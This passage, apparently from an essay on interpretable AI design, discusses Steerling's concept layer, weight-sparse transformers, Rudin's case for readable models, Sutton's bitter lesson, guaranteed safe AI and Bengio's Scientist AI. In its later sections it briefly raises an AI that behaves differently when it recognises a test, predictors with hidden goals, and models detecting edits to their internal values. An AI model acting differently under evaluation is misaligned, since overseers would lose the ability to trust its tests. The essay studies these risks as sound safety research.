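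Rating the same tokens against the wrong names would show how much of that 3.77 comes from a lenient judge. Training with scrambled labels would be closer to the absurd-model control. Guide Labs' summary of its pretraining experiments lists seven design choices, and none of the comparisons uses scrambled labels.

One of these experiments shows that the names can lose their meaning unnoticed. Early in training, Guide Labs gave the output layer the labelled concepts instead of the model's own predictions, which resembles independent training in image classifiers. When the company kept doing this half the time, the fit between tokens and names reached about 3.7. When it phased the labels out completely, the fit stayed near 2.6, but the model's accuracy was about the same in both cases.

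The recognition error of only 0.002 is also less informative than it looks, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If about eight are present and the error is averaged over all concepts, a model that always gave every concept the same small probability would have an error of about 0.0022.

Researchers have run something close to an absurd-model control on sparse autoencoders, which are used to find readable features in a trained language model. The technical report cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and others in which random autoencoders matched fully trained ones on two standard tests. One test involved changing features to edit the model's behaviour, so even a successful intervention may be weak evidence without a random baseline.

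### Steering by concept

A user can steer Steerling by adding a concept's vector to the hidden state while the model writes. Guide Labs tested this on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The judge, again Mistral Small 3.1, gave each text up to 2 points for expressing the concept and up to 2 for quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
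| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before further training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Before the further training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly Guide Labs added their vectors. Training on 1.2 trillion tokens had taught the model to recognise labelled concepts, but not to respond when someone changed its hidden state.

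Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to steering. One term in the loss rewarded it for activating the concept whose vector had been added, and another rewarded it for favouring words typical of that concept. The improved scores show that the model learned to do this, but they are weaker evidence of how it uses concepts when nobody is steering it. The combined score was about the same as the one from describing the concept in the prompt, although Guide Labs measured the prompt's score before the further training.

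### The cost in accuracy

Guide Labs compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, all trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The other models averaged 57.8%, ranging from 48.2% for Llama 2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. Because the models differ in training data as well as computation, this comparison does not show how much the concepts lowered Steerling's scores.

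In a better-controlled experiment, Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept module, using the same data and basic design. Some were ordinary models that predict the next token, and others were like Steerling. Guide Labs found that the module slightly reduced performance, and that this gap did not grow as the models received more computation. The result is encouraging, but all the concept models could use a residual, so it does not show that concepts alone are enough to write good text.

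Steerling is small by current standards. Its training took about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. It scores 46.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge where guessing gives 25% and leading models now score above 90%. It scores 8.5% on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises that leading models have largely solved.

### Cutting most of the connections

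In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make a network's connections readable without deciding in advance what any part should mean. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each weight matrix after each training step. They began with all the connections and gradually removed more, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A unit with only a few connections is easier to trace, but after training people still have to work out what it does.

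The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest group of units, called a circuit, that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

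One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit works in two steps:

1. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later component uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

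The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of their connections play no part in this task. Only some of the units kept the same meaning across the whole training set.

The search accepts only circuits that are sufficient for their task. To test whether a circuit was also necessary, Gao and colleagues disabled it and left the rest of the network working, which severely reduced performance. They also interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple. Each took a researcher about a day, including experiments that changed the units' values to check the descriptions.

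The strongest evidence came from a circuit that decides whether a list in the code is inside another list. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. In a simplified example, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one bracket gives 0.1. But two brackets among 100 tokens give only 0.02, so the circuit should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The researchers predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the complete model made it, as did dense models of similar ability. A hybrid model of a pendulum can be tested similarly by shortening the rod.

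### The price of sparse wiring

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. At a fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. The researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than Steerling's 8 billion parameters. They expect that nobody will be able to build leading models this way.

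They therefore tried to explain dense models with sparse ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with "bridges" at each layer that translate the units' values from one to the other. Training rewarded making the same predictions when the computation switched between the two models partway through.

In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. In the other test, they changed a signal for the kind of statement at the start of a line, and the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They show that the bridges can find useful ways to control a dense model, but the dense model's own computation may not follow the sparse circuit.

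The search for circuits also needs a control, because a flexible search might assemble a working circuit from parts that the network normally uses for something else. Running the search on a network with random weights would show how often this happens. Gao and colleagues compared their sparse models mainly with trained dense ones. They acknowledge that fixing units at their average values is an imperfect test and that full confidence in the circuits would require a stricter one.

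*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of circuits. It tested OpenAI's sparse coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the study's checks, far more than in the dense models. The dense models serve as a control, because a procedure that could invent a convincing explanation for any weight would have done equally well on them.

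## How general-purpose AI differs from a physical system

Designers of concept layers and sparse transformers, like designers of hybrid physics models, fix part of a model's structure and let training supply the rest. In physics, this worked best when engineers had equations that experts agreed on, parameters with units, independent measurements of internal quantities, simulations in which they knew the truth, and a misfit that was small compared with what the equations explained. Designers of general-purpose AI have much less of this outside help.

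### The help that physics provides

Experts had agreed on the pendulum's equation long before anyone trained a network on it, but physics rarely supplies an equation that is ready to use. Smidt (2026), in *Physics Is Different*, points out that the Schrödinger equation describes all systems of electrons and nuclei, but physicists can solve it exactly only for hydrogen. For anything larger they use approximations, and they often know how these go wrong. For instance, the standard method for materials underestimates an electrical property called the band gap, so researchers are wary of its band gap predictions. No comparable law describes how a customer will react to an email. Some tasks for general-purpose AI do have exact rules. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, note that the rules of the board game Go fit on one page of code. But a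 general-purpose assistant also has to handle tasks without such rules, such as writing the email.

ω₀ has a unit of measurement, so an engineer can check it with a ruler. The internal numbers of a neural network have no natural scale. In a simple network, if one neuron's output doubles and every weight that multiplies it halves, the predictions stay the same. Naming the neuron does not fix its scale, and people may disagree about what the name covers. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "harm", which has edge cases where people dispute whether anyone was harmed.

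A language model is easier to observe and experiment on than a river catchment, but its concepts are harder to check. A computer can record every number inside a language model, change any of them and process the same text again, whereas a hydrologist cannot see most of the water under a catchment or rerun last winter with less snow. However, the hydrologist can compare a river model with soil sensor readings that don't depend on the model. For a concept such as "Risk and Danger", the only reference is the opinion of people, or of another language model, about whether a passage involves risk. We can use that opinion to check whether the concept's value suits the passage, but not to determine how much the concept should influence the next word.

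Most known parameter errors in hybrid models were measured in simulations, where the researcher chose the true value. Particle physicists also rely on simulators for real experiments. Smidt describes how they train networks on simulated detector signals and then check them against control samples of real data. They also store a small random sample of the collisions that their filters would have discarded, in case the filters have a hidden bias. AI researchers can set up a small task with a known answer, such as adding two handwritten digits. But nobody has a simulator of human conversation with internal variables known to be correct, so success on the small task provides little evidence about a large language model.

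Finally, friction is a small correction to a pendulum's motion, but in the predator-prey test the equations left out the main process, and the hybrid model's forecasts were worse than those of a network with no physics. In language, named concepts leave out a great deal. When the residual was removed from a small version of Steerling, the model lost almost half of its advantage over guessing on one test.

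### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment, should use models people can read directly instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates the first. It can't be completely faithful, because if it computed exactly what the original does, nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right about the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user can't tell which cases those are.

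A model that closely imitates another can also mislead people about how the original works. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. In that case, the race term in ProPublica's model only compensated for the error of fitting a linear model to a nonlinear score.

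Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. On data from one Florida county, three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information. If clerks mistype 1% of those items, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed set of data. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

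Finite data usually allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model. Hydrologists call the same situation equifinality and treat it as a problem. Both views make sense because the goals differ. A court can use any accurate rule whose calculation people can follow, but an engineer who wants to know the density of the oil in a well needs the true value. Rudin makes a related distinction between explaining how a model works and explaining how the world works.

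Other researchers have objected to the argument on several grounds:

- *Some problems may need opaque models.* *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* says that readable algorithms cannot adequately model many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average. *Stop comparing spells* imagines a readable model that detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one that detects 85%. It replies that such gaps often reflect too little investment in the readable model.
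- *Readable models take expert work.* *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between interpretability and the effort of specialists. Rudin accepts the cost and argues that a flawed model costs more when the stakes are high.
- *Readable models can still need explaining.* *No silver bullet* points out that a decision tree can give redundant reasons. Suppose a tree first asks about age and then, whatever the answer, approves everyone with a steady income. The path for a young applicant lists both age and income, although income alone settled the matter. A computer can remove such redundancy efficiently.

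Rudin's evidence is strongest for data that already consist of meaningful quantities, such as age and past offences. For other data, one can still reasonably expect a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes the two as tending to move in opposite directions. For photographs, Rudin's main example is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, such as a particular sparrow's head. It adds up the similarities to choose a label, and is about as accurate as the networks it is based on. However, an ordinary neural network still computes the similarities, so a user can see which heads it matched but not why it rated them as similar.

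Text is further than photographs from the cases that best support Rudin's argument. Guide Labs cites Rudin's paper in its report on Steerling, but neither Steerling nor the sparse transformers match ordinary language models given the same compute. According to the Rashomon argument, a readable model probably exists when the set of accurate models is large. The argument doesn't provide a way to find one, and nobody knows whether the set for a task as varied as writing contains a model small enough for a person to follow.

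### Sutton's bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Computation keeps getting cheaper, while human knowledge takes effort to add and tends to make a system harder to scale. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off.

In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go followed the same course about 20 years later, with programs that also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed programs built on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers also gave up hand-designed descriptions of edges and shapes. Sutton recommends building in only methods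 that let a system discover things, because the world is endlessly complex.

Some results from physics support Sutton's lesson. An LSTM without any hydrology predicted the flow of British rivers better than a sound river model with constant parameters, and most of the benefit of Hamiltonian networks came from a much weaker assumption than conservation of energy. But the lesson still leaves room for building in the rules of a problem. In the chess and Go examples, designers built in the rules of the game and let computation find the strategy. The laws of motion are more like the rules of Go than like advice on how to play it, and NeuralGCM, which has those laws built in, was competitive with the best purely learned weather models.

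General-purpose AI also has more data to learn from. In Quanta Magazine's *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI* (2025), Miles Cranmer says machine learning is very good with massive amounts of data and bad with very few examples. His software, PySR, searches for equations that fit the data and favours the kind of mathematics physicists already use. A hydrologist may have data from a few hundred catchments, while developers train language models on trillions of tokens. Built-in knowledge therefore adds less to general AI, even where someone can write it down.

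Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that machine learning cannot do without theory, because any method of generalising from data must start from some assumptions. Sutton's essay allows for some assumptions, such as the convolution built into modern vision networks, which applies the same calculation at every position in an image. Such a general assumption makes learning easier but doesn't give a reader a named quantity to inspect.

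Sutton's argument is about performance, so a hospital could accept it and still choose a weaker model that its staff can check. A company competing to sell the most capable assistant has less reason to make that choice.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose leaving the capable AI opaque and making other parts of the system readable. Their design, guaranteed safe AI, has three components. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI's behaviour meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

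For example, engineers might want to prove that a self-driving car will not hit anyone. The car's driving network can be as complicated as they like. The proof needs a model of how cars and pedestrians move, and a definition of a collision. How much the proof is worth depends on where the world model comes from, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possibilities by how much safety each would give if it worked:

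| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models, tested against models made by people |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

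The constraint therefore applies to the AI's behaviour, which has to pass the verifier. The AI itself is learned, as is most of the world model in complex settings, and part of the specification may be too. One proposed design writes the specification in logic but uses neural networks to recognise the human concepts in it. If such a network is used to identify harm, the proof covers only what the network classifies as harm, which may not match what people mean by it. The named score in a concept bottleneck has the same weakness, and adding a formal proof does not remove that weakness.

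Guaranteed safe AI mostly uses explicit uncertainty where a hybrid model would use a learned residual. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest specifying a set of things a person might do and having the verifier check all of them. Unlike a residual, this set cannot hide an error by fitting it. Suppose a car needs two seconds to stop, and the model allows pedestrians to move at up to 3 metres per second in any direction. The car may then drive only where nobody is within 6 metres of its path, so it could hardly use an ordinary street. Reducing the limit to 1.5 metres per second halves the distance but leaves out anyone who runs. A wider set makes the proof more likely to apply but leaves the AI able to do less.

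An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the guarantee can include the model's own uncertainty. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. But ε is hard to know. Engineers can estimate it from past cases only if new cases resemble them, and the paper itself predicts that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

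Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate world models are possible. This is plausible, but the AI's world model could be as opaque as an LSTM that predicts river flow. They argue more convincingly that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets people see and dispute them.

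Existing AI systems with hand-written world models are narrow. They include aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, whose surroundings engineers know or can control. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* sets out a research programme for AI that deals with people or economies, where even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

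### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues also want an explicit world model, but they would build the AI around it. Their Scientist AI would answer questions with probabilities instead of pursuing goals. Its world model would generate theories that explain the data, expressed as statements linked by cause and effect. A second network, the inference machine, would use these theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question.

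The form of the theories is constrained, and so is the choice among them. Each theory receives a weight:

weight ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data under the theory

A theory that needs 10 more bits than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. The system averages over all plausible theories instead of relying on one, which should make it less overconfident. Neural networks learn both to generate the theories and to answer questions.

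This arrangement can hold what the readable theories leave out in two places, one of which is the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues expect its direct answers to remain generally uninterpretable, like a physicist's quick judgement about how water will flow. A user could ask for increasingly detailed explanations, but the network may not have reached its answer by the steps they describe.

The other place is the world model itself, where the generator could specify the weights of an opaque predictor as part of a theory if no compact theory works. Bengio and colleagues call this a last resort, because such a theory would be very long. With enough data, however, the added length does little to rule it out. A predictor with a million 16-bit weights adds 16 million bits. If it improves the prediction of each observation by a tenth of a bit, 160 million observations make up for its length,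 and a language model's training data can contain trillions of tokens. A compact theory that explained the data equally well would still score better, but there may not be one for much of human behaviour.

The weighting also leaves an old problem unsolved. If two theories predict all the data equally well, only their lengths separate them, and length depends on the language they are written in. Bengio and colleagues say that the choice of language is important. They also stress that the training objective has a single best solution, but such a solution can still be wrong, as the smallest-residual method's was for the Duffing spring.

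This matters most when the system has to judge whether a statement is true. It is supposed to distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that it can learn from text without treating all of it as true. The data record only what people wrote. The truth of X is an untrained variable, and it needs independent checks as much as soil moisture does. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has since added a step that transforms the training data to separate facts from statements about those facts. This step could supply reference values for truth if the claims it labels as facts are true.

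Earlier critics of question-answering AI pointed out that answers can change the world, for example when an election forecast influences voters. Bengio and colleagues propose having the system predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In July 2026, LawZero published a formal argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals, because it never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger systems that act on the predictions. The argument also doesn't establish that people could interpret how an honest predictor reaches its answers.

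Scientist AI was still under development in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. When Bengio and colleagues proposed it, researchers had tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular fields, and the team knew of no attempt at the scale of leading AI models. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale.

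### Reading ordinary models after training

The alternative is to study ordinary models after training, which does not reduce their accuracy and works on models already in use. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) divides this work into mechanistic interpretability, which examines a model's inner workings, and local explanations of particular outputs.

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue for this approach in science. They say that opaque networks predict better than readable substitutes and contain detailed representations of physical systems that people may be able to extract. In one of their examples, researchers used SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to a network's output, to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow. They then trained a controller with rewards based on those structures, and it controlled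 the flow very effectively. That result supports the explanation better than a plausible picture would, because a wrong explanation would probably have produced a worse controller. Similarly, hydrologists used a probe to read soil moisture from an ordinary LSTM at least as well as hybrid models computed it.

Vinuesa and colleagues also warn that explanations can be illusory, especially when they resemble human reasoning, and that researchers need to test whether these explanations match real causes inside the network. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* says that an explanation that only reproduces a model's results describes one way the model might work, not necessarily how it does work.

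Rudin's objection applies fully to an explanation meant to replace the whole model, but a narrower claim can survive it. Researchers who studied a sparse transformer's bracket-counting circuit could predict that long lists would cause it to make errors without explaining everything the model did. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that understanding a model's mechanism could support stronger safety estimates than ordinary tests do, but they argue that such estimates still depend on strong assumptions, such as that the test inputs resemble those the model will receive later. A system that can recognise a test might behave differently during it.

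Recent experiments at LawZero raise a related difficulty for tests that change a model's internal values. The researchers switched off some values, or added random noise to them, while a model processed one sentence, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could all identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Shortening a pendulum's rod changes only the rod, but a language model's response to an edited value may partly reflect the disturbance itself. Researchers therefore need to compare that response with the response to a meaningless edit of the same size.

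Interpreting a model after training also depends on knowing what to look for. Wetzel and colleagues note that checking whether a network has learned a concept researchers already suspect is usually easy, but finding a new one is usually very difficult. Hydrologists knew to look for soil moisture, whereas in a general-purpose model the concept that matters may be one nobody has thought of. A design with named concepts does not avoid this problem, because any concept missing from the list ends up in the unnamed part of the model.
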